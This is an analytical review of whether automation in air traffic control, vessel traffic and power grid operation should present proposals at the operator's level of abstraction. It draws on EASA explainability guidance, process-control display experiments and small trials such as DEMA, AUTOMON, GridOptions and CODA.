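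The accompanying text defines this level as "the degree of details provided within the explanation", which is separate from abstraction in Rasmussen's sense, although the name suggests level alignment. By this definition, a designer who shortened "turn SAS123 right by 6 degrees to avoid KLM456" to "turn SAS123 right" would have changed the level of abstraction, even though the controller would still be looking at a movement.

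EXP-12 comes closer to level alignment. It says that explanations should let the user judge whether a decision or action is appropriate. Its examples of what to include are the goal behind an action, the sources of the data, the weight given to each factor, and any trade-off the system has made between operational needs, economic needs and risk. EASA therefore treats goals as one useful part of an explanation and doesn't require the software to put them first.

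EASA expects the amount of detail to vary. Users need concise explanations when time is short, and the system can give them more detail when the workload is low. Novices may need more than experts, and users who distrust a system may want more before they accept its proposals. A designer can vary the detail this way and still keep RAW's constant level. Every border request could present a goal and a rule, and the software could leave out the figures for seconds and fuel when time is short.

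EXP-14 covers who sets the level, and it describes three ways to do so:

- The designer sets a default during development.
- The user adjusts it, possibly before work begins.
- The system adapts it to the context, within limits that the designer has fixed.

EASA doesn't rank these, but it warns that an explanation can defeat its own purpose if it doesn't suit the user's needs or experience. Under EXP-16, users should also be able to get an explanation, or more detail, on request. This makes a fixed level less risky, because a controller who receives a question about goals can still ask for the heading.

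Under EXP-15, the applicant should consider how urgent the situation is, what the user needs and how the explanation affects the operation when deciding when to explain. Information should come before an action that affects the conduct of the operation, especially a short-term tactical action. A turn to avoid another aircraft would be one example. In a time-critical situation, however, EASA sees no benefit in explaining in real time, so the explanation can come afterwards.

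Another objective, HF-05, is in tension with RAW's rule of staying silent when the controller is busy. EASA observes that people under high workload and stress may fixate on one solution and stop considering others. In complex situations, it therefore wants advanced systems that work with people towards a shared goal to identify a poor strategy and argue for a better one. The objective and the rule are compatible if, under high workload, the system withholds proposals that only save fuel but still interrupts when the safety margin is shrinking.

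EASA also wants systems to choose a suitable channel when they need a person to cross-check a decision, for example a visual message when the person is already listening to something. A visual message would suit air traffic control, where controllers listen to the radio for much of their shift. Saghafian and colleagues cite work on automated vehicles in which vibration directed attention better than sounds or images did, though vibration can't explain a trade-off.

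None of this is binding yet. EASA's certification rules for large aeroplanes include human factors requirements for the flight deck, which could be a starting point for AI in the cockpit. Issue 02 found no requirements covering all of air traffic management to which new ones for AI could be added. Bailey reports that the rulemaking proposal of November 2025 includes guidance on human factors, and quotes the aim of systems that are "both technically reliable and operationally understandable".

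EASA's draft Issue 03 (2026), released in June, extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft's opening chapters, summarises operational explainability as giving the user the right information, in the right detail, at the right moment. Under that summary, the designer would have to decide what is right for a particular controller. In its September conference paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. A designer who fixes every request at level 5 would need evidence that controllers will be working on goals when the requests arrive.

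## The argument for matching the operator's level

The case for level alignment has four premises:

1. A message at another level makes the operator translate it before deciding.
2. Translating costs time and attention, and it pulls the operator away from current work.
3. The software can translate more cheaply, without losing anything the decision needs.
4. The operator will accept a decision made in those terms, and can answer for it.

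If all four are true, the software should do the translating. "Another level" here means any level other than the one at which the operator has to decide.

The damage depends on which premise is false. If operators translate effortlessly, matching their level is unnecessary but fairly harmless. If the translated message omits something important, operators may make a faster but worse decision than they would with the original. If they don't trust the translated message, they will reject it or spend the saved time checking it.

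### Premise 1: the operator has to translate

Most of the evidence for the first premise comes from control rooms, where a traditional display shows the state of each component and operators work out for themselves what the plant is doing. *The Effects of Providing Functionally Abstracted Information in Process Control Tasks* (Ham and Yoon, 2000) describes three experiments with a simulation of a nuclear power plant's secondary cooling system. This system boils water with heat from the reactor, drives turbines with the steam, condenses the steam and pumps the water back. The simulated faults included stuck valves, pumps that ran too fast and a ruptured tube.

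The first experiment compared three displays. All showed the plant's goals and the state of its components, and two added information from a higher level of Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy.

| Display | Added information | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | None | |
| PG | Generalised function | The flow through each valve |
| PA | Abstract function | Whether more water enters a steam generator than leaves it |

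Participants diagnosed faults best with PG, second best with PA and worst with P. Much of this difference is due to the task. If a valve sticks shut after the operator has commanded it to open, an operator using P has to infer the missing flow from water levels and pressures elsewhere, whereas PG displays the flow on the screen.

Ham and Yoon offer two explanations for why the more abstract information helped less. One is that the balances of mass and energy are two steps away from the components, and PA left out the step in between, so participants had trouble connecting the two. The other is that balances may be less useful for diagnosis. On either explanation, the most useful information was at the level of the question participants had to answer, which was whether a particular component was working. If higher levels were always better, PA would have helped more than PG.

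PG also contained more information than P, so its advantage might not come from levels at all. The researchers answer that extra information doesn't help by itself, and cite an earlier experiment by Yoon and Hammer which found that it could make diagnosis worse. But this only shows that extra information can fail to help. The comparison between PG and PA is more convincing, because each adds one kind of information to the same base.

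Janzen and Vicente studied where people direct their attention. Their student participants ran DURESS II, a simulated system of two water reservoirs. Ham and Yoon report in *Design of Information Content and Layout for Process Control* that those who often used high-level functional information performed better than those who relied mainly on physical information. This is only a correlation, and participants who understood the system well may have chosen to look at the higher levels.

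People also need to know the concepts at a level before information at that level can save them work. *Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design* compared experts in the physics of heat and fluids with novices on an earlier version of the same simulation. Participants watched a scenario, diagnosed what had happened and recalled the state of the system. In their summary of this line of research, Ham and Yoon wrote that a display based on the abstraction hierarchy could support reasoning better than one with physical variables alone, but that people needed theoretical knowledge to get the most from it. Controllers know the separation rules thoroughly, so a message about a border margin should suit them, but a message about a less familiar goal, such as the climate effect of a route, might require a new translation.

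The first premise may also fail when the controller is experienced. An experienced controller who sees two converging aircraft may recognise the situation and know at once what a right turn would do, without any conscious translation. A message about goals could make the controller deliberate over something they would have settled by recognition. One of the two basic aims of Vicente and Rasmussen's *Ecological Interface Design* is that a display should not force people to process information at a higher level than the task requires. Their levels are skill-, rule- and knowledge-based behaviour, a different scale from LACC, but a request to weigh a goal against a rule tends to require more reasoning than a familiar turn.

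This objection seems right for routine turns. A controller who only has to confirm an ordinary turn might do better if shown the turn itself. SAS123 is different because the controller has to judge whether an exception is worth asking for, which takes some deliberation however well they know the traffic. Recognition also depends on what is visible. The radar screen shows where SAS123 is, but not the distance saved, which is the difference between two routes the aircraft hasn't flown. Even an expert needs to calculate or estimate that distance, or get it from the software.

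### Premise 2: translating is costly

Ham and Yoon's other two experiments provide better evidence about the drawbacks of showing more information. They compared PG, the display that had worked best, with two fuller ones. PGA added the balances of mass and energy. The third display had the same content as PGA but grouped each balance with the flows that produced it, so participants could see how the levels were connected. The researchers used plain numbers and bars throughout to separate the effect of the information from that of clever graphics. By contrast, eleven of the twelve earlier studies they list included graphics that made functional information visible.

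In the second experiment, twelve undergraduates, four on each display, diagnosed nine unfamiliar faults. In the third, fifteen graduate students, five on each display, had a harder task. They had to bring at least three water levels or pressures into a set range and hold them there for the rest of an eight-minute problem. Partway through, a fault occurred at an unpredictable time, and they had to find it while keeping the plant within the range. No participant in either experiment had worked in process control, and they trained for three to four hours.

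The table gives averages for the main measures. "Deviation" is the plant's total distance from its target ranges, and p is the probability of differences at least this large if the displays had no effect.

| | PG | PGA | PGA content, grouped | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Second experiment** | | | | |
| Diagnosis time (seconds) | 220 | 140 | 126 | 0.31 |
| Warning alarms | 38.8 | 15.4 | 9.0 | 0.04 |
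| **Third experiment** | | | | |
| Deviation before the fault | 324 | 310 | 271 | 0.47 |
| Deviation after the fault | 394 | 210 | 59 | 0.001 |
| Alarms for exceeding a limit | 89.2 | 43.5 | 25.1 | 0.0006 |
| Automatic recoveries | 1.23 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.008 |

The second experiment is weak evidence. Average diagnosis time fell by more than 40% between PG and the grouped display, but individual results varied so much that this could easily be chance. Only one of the six measures, warning alarms, differed significantly. If the six measures were independent and there were no real effect, the chance of at least one such difference would be about one in four.

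The third experiment provides much stronger evidence. Eight of its eleven measures differed significantly between displays, although some of the measures overlap. Before the fault, participants did about equally well with all three displays. Afterwards, the plant's total deviation from its targets was 85% smaller with the grouped display than with PG. The comparison between PGA and the grouped display is especially useful because both contained the same information. With PGA, participants had to work out for themselves which flows explained which balance, and their deviation after the fault was more than three times as large as with the grouped display.

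This pattern fits the second premise. Connecting the levels was a small burden when participants had attention to spare, but a large one when they had to diagnose a fault and run the plant at the same time. A controller who receives a request in heavy traffic is closer to the second situation. The researchers also redesigned the grouped display between the two experiments, so the stronger results may be partly due to the better layout.

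Burns also used a simulated power plant, to compare three displays that differed in how closely together, in space and time, they showed related information from different levels. Participants detected faults fastest with a less integrated display, but diagnosed them fastest and most accurately with the most integrated one. For a proposal like the one about SAS123, the software has already detected the conflict, so the controller's task is closer to diagnosis.

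All of these experiments tested displays with which participants found the faults and chose the remedies themselves, with no machine proposal to accept or refuse. Most participants were beginners. Nine of the twelve earlier studies on Ham and Yoon's list used only students, two used experienced operators, and one used both students and nurses. The best display in the third experiment covered several levels and showed the links between them, whereas level alignment means choosing one level for the message. The results support the claim that linking levels is hard work for a busy person, but they don't directly support showing only one level.

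The second premise also says that translation pulls the operator away from current work. Psychologists have studied something similar with large letters made of small ones, such as an H made of small S's. Hübner (2000) notes that people usually perform better when the letter they have to identify is at the same level, large or small, as the one before. Yeari and Goldsmith (2011) had participants identify the large and small letters in turn within a single trial. Responses took longer when the objects had three levels of structure than when they had two, so the time to refocus seems to grow with the number of levels crossed.

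The levels in these experiments are visual wholes and their parts, so they differ in aggregation. Moving from a heading to the reason for it is a different kind of shift, and it may take much longer or hardly any time. The results therefore can't be applied directly to the Score, where a message at level 3 would send the controller down to level 1 or 2 and back up. At most, the letter experiments make it more plausible that changing levels itself takes time.

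Matching the operator's level may help less than the premise suggests, for two reasons. First, much of the disruption from an interruption is the same at any level. In the comparison of air, vessel and train traffic, the operators' main difficulty was shifting between general monitoring and a single problem. A request about SAS123 causes that shift however well it is worded.

Second, controllers may check the traffic anyway. Suppose that translating a level 3 message takes 30 seconds, that a level 5 message takes 5 seconds longer to read, and that checking it against the radar screen also takes 30 seconds, since the check involves much the same work (all of these figures are invented). The average saving is then

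saving = 30 − 5 − 30c seconds,

where c is the share of requests that the controller checks. A controller who never checks saves 25 seconds per request. One who checks half of them saves 10, and one who checks more than five out of six loses time.

An optional check still helps on a busy shift, when the controller can look into the doubtful cases and let the others through. But how much work this saves depends on the controller's trust in the automation, and on whether the controller can tell from the message alone which cases are doubtful.

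### Reviewing an AI agent's plan or its steps

People who use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, face a similar choice between approving the whole plan in advance and following the steps one by one. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study of 248 people who used a language-model agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulated environment. The researchers varied whether people took part in the planning, the execution, both or neither.

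The agent worked well when it had a good plan and people were involved in the execution where necessary. But participants tended to trust plans that merely looked plausible. The same could happen with any design that asks a person to approve a summary, since a fluent, sensible-looking summary may discourage them from checking the underlying work for errors.

A plan differs from its steps mostly in size and timing. A ten-step plan for booking a flight can be just as concrete as any single step. A higher-level version would state what the booking achieves and which limit it breaks, for example that the flight arrives before noon but costs 40 euros more than the user allowed. The experiment didn't test such messages. A user who cared about the budget would probably spot the problem sooner in that message than in a list of ten steps, but might never notice that the agent had entered the wrong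 passport number.

### Premise 3: the software can translate without loss

The third premise makes a claim about effort, which is the simpler part, and a claim about content. Once the software has calculated two routes, it can find the differences in their lengths and border margins in almost no time. Most of the work comes earlier, when designers decide which goals and rules each type of request should include.

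The claim about content needs a more exact condition. Let w(s) be the message the software would send in situation s, k(s) what the operator already knows, and d(s) the decision the operator would make with full information. For any two situations s and s′ that the software might face:

if w(s) = w(s′) and k(s) = k(s′), then d(s) = d(s′).

When two situations call for different decisions, the operator must be able to tell them apart using the message or something they already know. The message can leave out everything else. For example, it could omit the exact heading if no possible heading would change the controller's decision.

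The published request about SAS123 doesn't meet this condition, because it leaves out the size of the saving. Designers can't check every pair of situations, so they would have to look for cases where experienced controllers decide differently and then compare the messages.

The condition depends on k(s), so the same wording can be adequate for one operator and inadequate for another. A controller who has just heard a pilot report turbulence near the border doesn't need the message to mention it, but a colleague who has just taken over the position does. The premise fails whenever the message omits a fact that would have changed the decision and that the operator has no other way of knowing.

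### Premise 4: the operator accepts the decision

A controller may refuse a proposal even if it is accurate, well timed and at the right level. Svensson and Peukert (2022), in *User Experiences and Expectations Towards Automation and Safety in Air Traffic Control*, note that controllers in earlier studies resisted automation, which might lead them not to use it. Matching the controller's level removes one cause of resistance, the effort of understanding a proposal, but it doesn't address resistance from controllers who understand the proposal and would have solved the conflict another way.

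Westin, Borst and Hilburn use the term "strategic conformance" for the match between how a machine solves a problem and how the operator does. They tested its effect in simulations for a European project called MUFASA. Controllers first resolved conflicts by hand. Later they worked with what appeared to be an automated adviser, but each of its proposals was a recording of either the controller's own earlier solution to the same conflict or a colleague's different one. The researchers disguised the traffic so that the controllers wouldn't recognise it.

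The controllers accepted their own solutions more often than their colleagues' and responded to them faster. The two kinds of proposal looked alike, so the difference came from the solutions themselves. Rewording a colleague's solution as a choice between a goal and a rule wouldn't make it the controller's own.

However, the controllers also rejected some of their own solutions. They may not solve the same conflict the same way every time, or they may judge a solution more harshly when they think it comes from a machine. Inconsistency would make personalised software hard to build, with no stable method to copy. If controllers are biased against machines, they would sometimes reject even a perfect copy of their own solution.

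MAHALO, a later European project, used machine learning to personalise the advice and also varied how much of the reasoning behind it controllers could see. Controllers didn't consistently respond better to either personalised or more transparent advice. A display can also be made more transparent without presenting advice at a better-chosen level, for example by showing detailed reasoning about headings but not the purpose of the turn.

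One experiment suggests that more insight can even make people less willing to follow advice. *Ecological interface design* (2017), which shares its main title with Vicente and Rasmussen's paper, describes a simulated air traffic control task in which participants supervised automation that gave advice and could be affected by a sensor failure. When the display showed explicit links between means and ends, participants appeared to lean towards taking control, whether or not there was a fault. Taking control is sensible when the advice rests on bad data, but when nothing is wrong it cancels the reduction in workload that the advice was meant to bring.

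These experiments weaken the fourth premise as a general claim about acceptance, but a proposal can be useful even if it is refused. If a controller turns down the exception for SAS123 because a 2-mile saving isn't worth a phone call, the message has still helped the controller decide. Refusals do harm when the controller misunderstands the trade-off or rejects an unfamiliar method that would have worked just as well. Level alignment may reduce the misunderstandings. To find out, researchers would have to record why controllers refuse, because an acceptance rate doesn't separate harmful refusals from sound ones.

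### Who answers for the turn

The fourth premise concerns responsibility as well as acceptance. The executive controller is legally responsible for what happens in the sector, but under level alignment may approve an exception without considering the turn that uses it.

Suppose the controller agrees to let SAS123 pass 0.8 miles from the border, and the neighbouring controller agrees too. The software then turns the aircraft a minute later than it should, and SAS123 comes too close to KLM456. The controller can explain the border decision, since they knew the size of the breach and had the neighbour's consent, but they can't explain the timing of the turn because nobody asked them about it.

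This isn't unusual in itself. When a controller gives a pilot a new heading, the crew and the autopilot decide exactly how to fly the turn, and the controller doesn't answer for a mistake in the cockpit. But the crew are trained, licensed and responsible for their part. If software carries out the controller's decisions in a similar way, somebody has to be responsible for that part too, such as the manufacturer or the air traffic service. As long as the law holds the executive controller responsible for everything, that controller can reasonably want to see the turn before agreeing to it. The time this takes would reduce the saving expected under premise 2.

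To help settle what each party approved, the software could store the message, the reply, the chosen turn and the fallback for every request. An investigator could then tell whether the controller had made a poor decision or had been misled by bad information.

### When matching the method and matching the level conflict

Strategic conformance concerns what the software proposes, and level alignment concerns how it describes the proposal. A designer can often achieve both by having the software pick the solution the controller would probably have chosen and describe it in terms of the decision the controller still has to make. But the two goals can conflict.

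Software that matches the controller's method may have nothing to ask the controller about. If a controller always kept aircraft well away from the sector border, even when this made the route longer, software that copied this habit would choose the left turn for SAS123. That turn breaks no rule and needs no exception, so the controller would never learn of the shorter route. If the detour were 12 miles, that could be a real loss. RAW depends on software proposing something the controller might not have considered, which is almost the opposite of conformance.

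The other conflict arises because a message about goals can leave out the method. A controller who dislikes late, sharp turns may agree to an exception near the border without realising that the software's plan includes such a turn. The disagreement then comes up only when the aircraft starts to turn.

An invented example shows how this could mislead an evaluation. Suppose controllers accept 80 of 100 requests when the message gives only the goal and the rule, then cancel 20 of those turns because they dislike the method. If the message also described the turn, they would accept 60 from the start. The first message's acceptance rate is 20 percentage points higher, but both messages lead to the same 60 turns, and the first leaves controllers with 20 last-minute corrections. A fair test of level alignment should therefore count cancelled turns as well as accepted requests.

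Adding a few words about the method would avoid most of these surprises. The request about SAS123 could begin "By an early right turn, SAS123 can avoid KLM456", followed by the saving and the border margin. The opening describes a movement, so the message would mix levels, but the decision would still be about a goal and a rule. The extra words would be useful when controllers often disagree about the method, but would only lengthen the message for a type of turn that nobody objects to.

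Naming the method does let controllers reject a good proposal out of habit. But they may have a good reason for the habit that the software doesn't account for, such as experience of how aircraft behave in a strong wind. A controller who objects to the early turn could ask for a later one and keep the exception, provided that the software lets controllers change a proposal as well as accept or reject it.

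## Trials with traffic controllers and vessel operators

When the RAW article appeared in 2022, no controller had answered a request like the one about SAS123. Since then, researchers at Linköping University and their partners have shown related designs to air traffic controllers, vessel traffic operators and power grid operators, in groups of at most eight people. In all but one trial, the assistant was a prototype that the researchers had scripted or operated by hand.

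### An assistant for en-route controllers

The example of the flight from Norway to Poland comes from a one-day workshop that Lundberg and colleagues held on the Digital Enroute Air Traffic Management Assistant (DEMA), a Swedish concept for handing some of a controller's work to software. Three experts attended in person: two with 25 and 35 years of experience, and one who had trained as a controller but never worked as one. A fourth took part online, and a fifth joined for the design work. Two of the controllers tried two prototypes in a traffic simulator while the others watched and commented.

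Both prototypes displayed the aircraft's routes (LACC level 2) and the location of the conflict (level 1), with a text window for the assistant's messages. Each message had a timer. If the controller did nothing, the assistant took a default action.

| | First prototype | Second prototype |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's task | Coordinate a route near the sector border | Manage one flight and resolve its conflicts with three others |
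| Where the traffic was | In another sector | In the controller's own sector |
| The controllers' verdict | Workable, but too detailed | Problematic, with the wrong details |

The first prototype used a variant of RAW, so the controllers' reactions to it are the closest evidence of what controllers think of that approach. Their complaint about too much detail fits level alignment, since someone deciding whether to coordinate may not need routes and positions. But the controllers said they objected because the traffic was in another sector, which might have bothered them at any level. Nobody tried a version that gave only the goal and the rule.

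The controllers objected to the second prototype mainly because traffic is uncertain and every flight affects the others. Any other aircraft could ask for a new route and disrupt the assistant's plan, and the controllers couldn't predict what the assistant would do then. They also worried about losing their skills if the assistant handled most conflicts and handed back the difficult ones. Lundberg and colleagues concluded that a delegated task has to be an independent process in focus, which this one wasn't.

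Because both prototypes showed the traffic at the same two levels, the level of abstraction can't explain why the controllers accepted one and doubted the other. The type of task seems to have mattered more.

The controllers then helped to design a third concept, and the researchers built a working prototype of it during the workshop. A flight like the one to Poland may have to wait up to 30 minutes before it can turn onto the direct route. Meanwhile, the controller has to keep testing that route with a probe, a tool that checks a possible path. With DEMA, the controller would give one instruction soon after take-off. The assistant would repeat the test until the route was clear of restricted areas, then open a second probe so that the controller could check for conflicts.

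Level doesn't explain why the controllers kept the conflict check for themselves either, since that check and the restricted-area check are both at level 2. The system the controllers use at work already has a probe for each check, and Lundberg and colleagues suspect that the controllers' trust depended more on these familiar tools than on the assistant. If so, designers would have to earn trust in the tools first. A simpler explanation is that a conflict check is more likely to be wrong, because other aircraft move and change their plans while a restricted area stays where it is.

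The third concept has had an easy test so far, since the people who judged it had just helped to design it. Its benefit depends on how busy controllers are, because a controller with time to keep probing would find the direct route just as early without the assistant. The workshop didn't measure how often controllers lack that time.

### An assistant for vessel traffic operators

In *Evaluation of a Digital Assistant Concept for Vessel Traffic Service Operators*, Praetorius, Lundberg and colleagues (2025) used the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a hidden person plays the part of the software so that researchers can try out a design before programming it. During a simulated watch, someone at a separate computer made messages appear on the operator's screens.

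Each message consisted of a short text and a symbol, called a glyph. The glyph showed what kind of situation was developing, such as a sudden loss of speed, which the researchers place at level 6. The text contained information at various LACC levels. Some messages only informed the operator, while in others the automation offered to take over a task, such as contacting a ship. The design also borrowed RAW's idea of a latest time for a decision.

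Four operators with 6 to 18 years in the job took part, from two Swedish centres. They worked through five scenarios lasting 5 to 30 minutes, in which ships left their routes, headed for shallow water, dragged their anchors or stopped sending their position. In three of the scenarios, the assistant could go from informing the operator to acting by itself. The operators thought aloud during the simulation, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

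The operators found the messages concise and relevant, and thought they would help when time was short. Their criticisms were mostly about other things:

- **Placement.** The messages appeared on a different screen from the ships they concerned. Operators had to stop monitoring the traffic to read a text box, and might miss an early sign of trouble while doing so.
- **Timing.** One operator was dealing with a ship that was dragging its anchor when a message pointed out that they hadn't looked at another area for 20 minutes.
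- **Basis.** Operators didn't always agree with the suggested solutions and couldn't tell what information these were based on.
- **Initiative.** The assistant started every exchange, and the operators couldn't ask it for anything. One of them said that "it delegated tasks to me".

Designers can use the complaint about the basis to learn what operators would want from a finished system. But it isn't evidence that real software would fail to provide this, because there was no software whose reasoning the operators could have traced.

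The complaint about initiative also applies to RAW, where the software decides when to consult the controller. A controller who wanted to know at 14:20 whether SAS123 could take a shorter route would have no way to ask.

All four operators preferred the radio for urgent contact with ships. They can hear from a voice whether the crew has understood, while someone on the bridge might press "acknowledge" without understanding the message. They wanted the display to show at least whether a message had been sent, received and acknowledged.

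Three of the four operators had attended earlier workshops for the project, so they may have been more favourable than newcomers. Two worked in a simulated area that wasn't their own, and events came faster than on a normal watch. The operators wore eye trackers, but Praetorius and colleagues hadn't yet analysed the recordings, so the finding that the messages drew attention away from the traffic is based on what the operators said and what the researchers saw.

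### Short messages and unfamiliar waters

A related trial appears to have produced the opposite result about brevity. Shore services monitor only about 10% of Sweden's 3,218-kilometre coast. In *Assisting anomaly detection in maritime shore-based operator work*, Praetorius, Lundberg and colleagues (2025) tested AUTOMON, a concept in which software would monitor the rest. When a ship behaved unusually, a text box on the chart described the problem and suggested a solution. Four operators, three of them from earlier workshops, each spent about 20 minutes on a simulated grounding and a simulated collision. This was also a Wizard of Oz trial, although the person running the scenarios sat in the same room.

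These operators welcomed the suggestions but found them too brief to help the ships involved much. The two results are compatible, because a message can contain enough for an operator to make a decision but too little for a ship's crew to know what to do. The request about SAS123 has the same problem when the controller has to explain it to the neighbouring sector.

The grounding happened within two minutes of the simulation's start, but the operators wanted 10 to 15 minutes' warning. A ship at 12 knots covers 0.4 nautical miles in two minutes and 2 to 3 nautical miles in 10 to 15. One operator thought an automatic call to the ship could still be useful at four in the morning, when everyone is tired, because it would give the operator time to prepare a better call.

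The operators also said that they would need thorough geographical knowledge to judge a suggestion about waters they didn't normally monitor. They know where the shallows are in their own area, but elsewhere they would need the depths and the ship's recent movements before they could accept even a well-worded proposal. Presenting a proposal at the operator's level of work is therefore not enough when the operator lacks local knowledge, which would often be the case with software that covers a whole coast.

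AUTOMON would also change the operators' role. They now look for problems themselves and give ships information in advance. With the software, they would react to problems it had found, sometimes outside their area of responsibility. The operators asked which should come first if an alarm from elsewhere arrived while a situation was developing in their own area.

### The Computer in Brussels

The drone study also began with a workshop, in which three of the four participants worked in air traffic control. They kept mentioning "The Computer in Brussels", their nickname for a central system that would tell controllers what to do. The researchers identified 19 possible problems from the discussion and developed five scenarios. They presented one scenario by video call to five people with a background in air traffic control.

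In that scenario, an ambulance helicopter approaches a hospital at low altitude and drones have to get out of its way. The participants asked what would happen if the helicopter landed somewhere else. They considered a no-fly zone that moves with the helicopter, a fixed temporary zone, and a tube of airspace reserved for it. If the designers had assumed that drones would fly freely and left tubes out of the system, a controller who thought a tube was the best solution couldn't create one.

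*Human Autonomy in Future Drone Traffic* uses this case to argue that autonomy at one level can prevent autonomy at another. The influence goes both ways:

- Decisions at a high level limit what people can do lower down. A controller can't create a tube if the system's basic frame doesn't include one.
- Freedom at a low level uses up the time for higher-level work. If a controller spent 10 seconds steering each of 100 drones (both figures are invented), one round would take nearly 17 minutes, with no time left for planning.

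With RAW's level 5 requests, the controller likewise has more time to think about the traffic as a whole but gives up control over how the software carries out the turn. The software also frames SAS123's situation as a choice between a shorter route and a border margin, and a controller who sees the situation differently can answer only yes or no.

*Human Autonomy in Future Drone Traffic* argues from a case, and the researchers didn't measure autonomy or compare two systems. They ran the simulated planning episode themselves, so the repeated movement between levels describes how designers used their own simulator. The paper notes that the simulator showed information only at levels 1 to 3, so the operator had to judge from individual conflicts whether the airspace was good enough. A display comparing the number of conflicts with a target might have made some of the movement unnecessary, but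 the researchers didn't try one.

### Power grid operators

People who run high-voltage grids face a similar problem. An overloaded line can set off a chain of failures, so operators look for ways to redirect the power before that happens. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020), Marot, Rozier and colleagues argued that operators had to deal with too much information and too many separate applications, and proposed an assistant with a single interactive interface. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) still described AI decision support in grid control rooms as in its infancy.

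GridOptions, at the grid operator TenneT, is one of the first such tools in actual use. It offers several strategies for preventing overloads within the next 24 hours, with evidence for and against each. The operator makes every decision and carries it out. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested it in the control room with all eight senior operators who use it. Each operator went through 11 small tasks. Three of them later worked freely on broader tasks while the researchers recorded them.

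The researchers divided the recorded work into 20 steps and assigned each to an LACC level or to operating the tool. The table shows the step counts.

| Level | Taking in information | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, frames | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5, effects | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4, values | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 3, generic | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, implementation | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, physical | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Operating the tool | 0 | 0 | 5 |

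The operators took in all their information at levels 1 to 3 and made all their decisions at levels 4 to 6. They read strategies and line loads, then decided whether there was a problem and which strategy was best. Level alignment is supposed to close this gap. The exact counts depend on the coding, since two of the level 4 decisions were to look at more detail, which another analyst might classify differently.

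The gap didn't seem to trouble the operators. All eight completed the small tasks, although four needed some help, and the three who worked freely gave the lowest possible workload scores. This is evidence against the premise that translation takes a lot of effort, at least for experienced people planning the next day without time pressure. But because those scores were already at the bottom of the scale, they can't show whether a message in terms of goals would have made the work easier.

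After choosing a strategy, the operators looked at the loads on individual lines. They sometimes skipped the last two steps, which were for looking up the exact switching actions, because they already knew which actions to take. If controllers checked RAW's requests as consistently as these operators did, the software's translation would save them little or no time. Viebahn and colleagues expect that people with less trust in AI would want to check the tool even more in a low-workload test like this one. The test included no poor suggestions, so it doesn't show whether the checks would have caught one.

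All eight operators rated their trust in AI at only 69.2 out of 100. The three who worked freely rated the tool's usability at 91.7, though the researchers had chosen two of them for their excellent results on the small tasks. Even so, the scores suggest that a tool can be easy to use without being fully trusted.

*Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (2022) also reports a test of a tool that recommends responses to possible failures in the grid. Operators solved a set of scenarios with and without its recommendations. This comparison can show whether a recommendation helps, but not whether it would help more if presented at another level of abstraction.

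### An assistant that adapts to the controller

CODA, a European project for en-route control, comes closest to building the workload monitor that RAW's designers assumed. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, describe an assistant that takes on non-critical tasks and leaves separation to the controller. It has three modes:

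- **Manual.** The assistant monitors the situation and informs the controller.
- **Proactive-Light.** It recommends an action and waits for confirmation.
- **Proactive-Strong.** It starts the action and notifies the controller, who can veto it.

The assistant chooses a mode based on the traffic, the controller's tasks and the controller's estimated mental state. Possible signs of mental state include brain activity, heart rate and eye movements. It also uses short-term predictions to change modes before a busy period begins.

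These modes are levels of automation. A message about a border exception could have the same wording in all three, and only the controller's part in the decision would change. Veyrié and colleagues held workshops with expert controllers to find out which tasks they would delegate, when the mode should change and which explanations were worth showing. The workshops produced a set of design requirements, and the researchers don't claim to have measured any benefit.

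CODA's summary of its final validation is more positive. It reports that a workshop, a small simulation and an exercise with controllers confirmed that predicting controllers' mental state is feasible, and that workload, stress and fatigue improved. This is encouraging for RAW's timing phase, but the project was assessing its own work. CODA is also far from operational use. *Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) puts it at technology readiness level 2, on a scale where 9 is a system proven in operation.

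### Whether anyone has compared two levels

None of these trials showed operators the same proposal at two levels of abstraction. Nylin and colleagues combined level and timing in a single principle, "the right level of information at the right time", so when a design based on that principle does well, it is hard to tell whether the level or the timing was responsible. In the vessel traffic trial, each message also mixed several levels. The operators' approval could have been due to the symbol, the wording or the brevity of the text.

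Poor placement and timing could also hide a real benefit. An operator who has to turn to another screen loses the same few seconds whether the message describes a movement or a trade-off. During an emergency, an operator may ignore even a well-worded message if it is unrelated to the emergency.

Lundberg, Duchevet and Spyrou (2026) propose evaluating systems by both LACC level and level of automation. This would help researchers describe how two messages differ, but they would still have to show both to operators. The vessel traffic simulator is already suitable for this because a researcher can make any message appear on the operator's screen, and could change only the wording while keeping the position and timing fixed. Each operator would see half the situations described as movements and half as a goal and a rule, with the same facts in both kinds of description.

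Such an experiment would need more people than any of these trials had. Four operators with no real preference, choosing at random, would all favour the goal-and-rule version one time in 16. By the usual statistical calculation, about 34 operators would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between the two versions. Finding that many could be difficult in a specialised field, since only eight people use GridOptions.

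## What the translation hides, and displays that keep it visible

A proposal worded as a goal and a rule deliberately leaves out the kind of detail that the grid operators at TenneT still checked. Leaving it out is safe as long as the operator finds two plans equally acceptable whenever they have the same result on every goal and the same margin on every rule.

In the notation used earlier for the two turns, G is a plan's result on a goal and M is its margin on a rule. For any two plans p and p′:

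if G(p) = G(p′) for every goal and M(p) = M(p′) for every rule, the operator would accept p whenever they would accept p′.

The condition fails if the operator cares about something that isn't among the goals and rules. It also assumes that the software worked out the results and margins from correct data. Two invented cases illustrate these problems.

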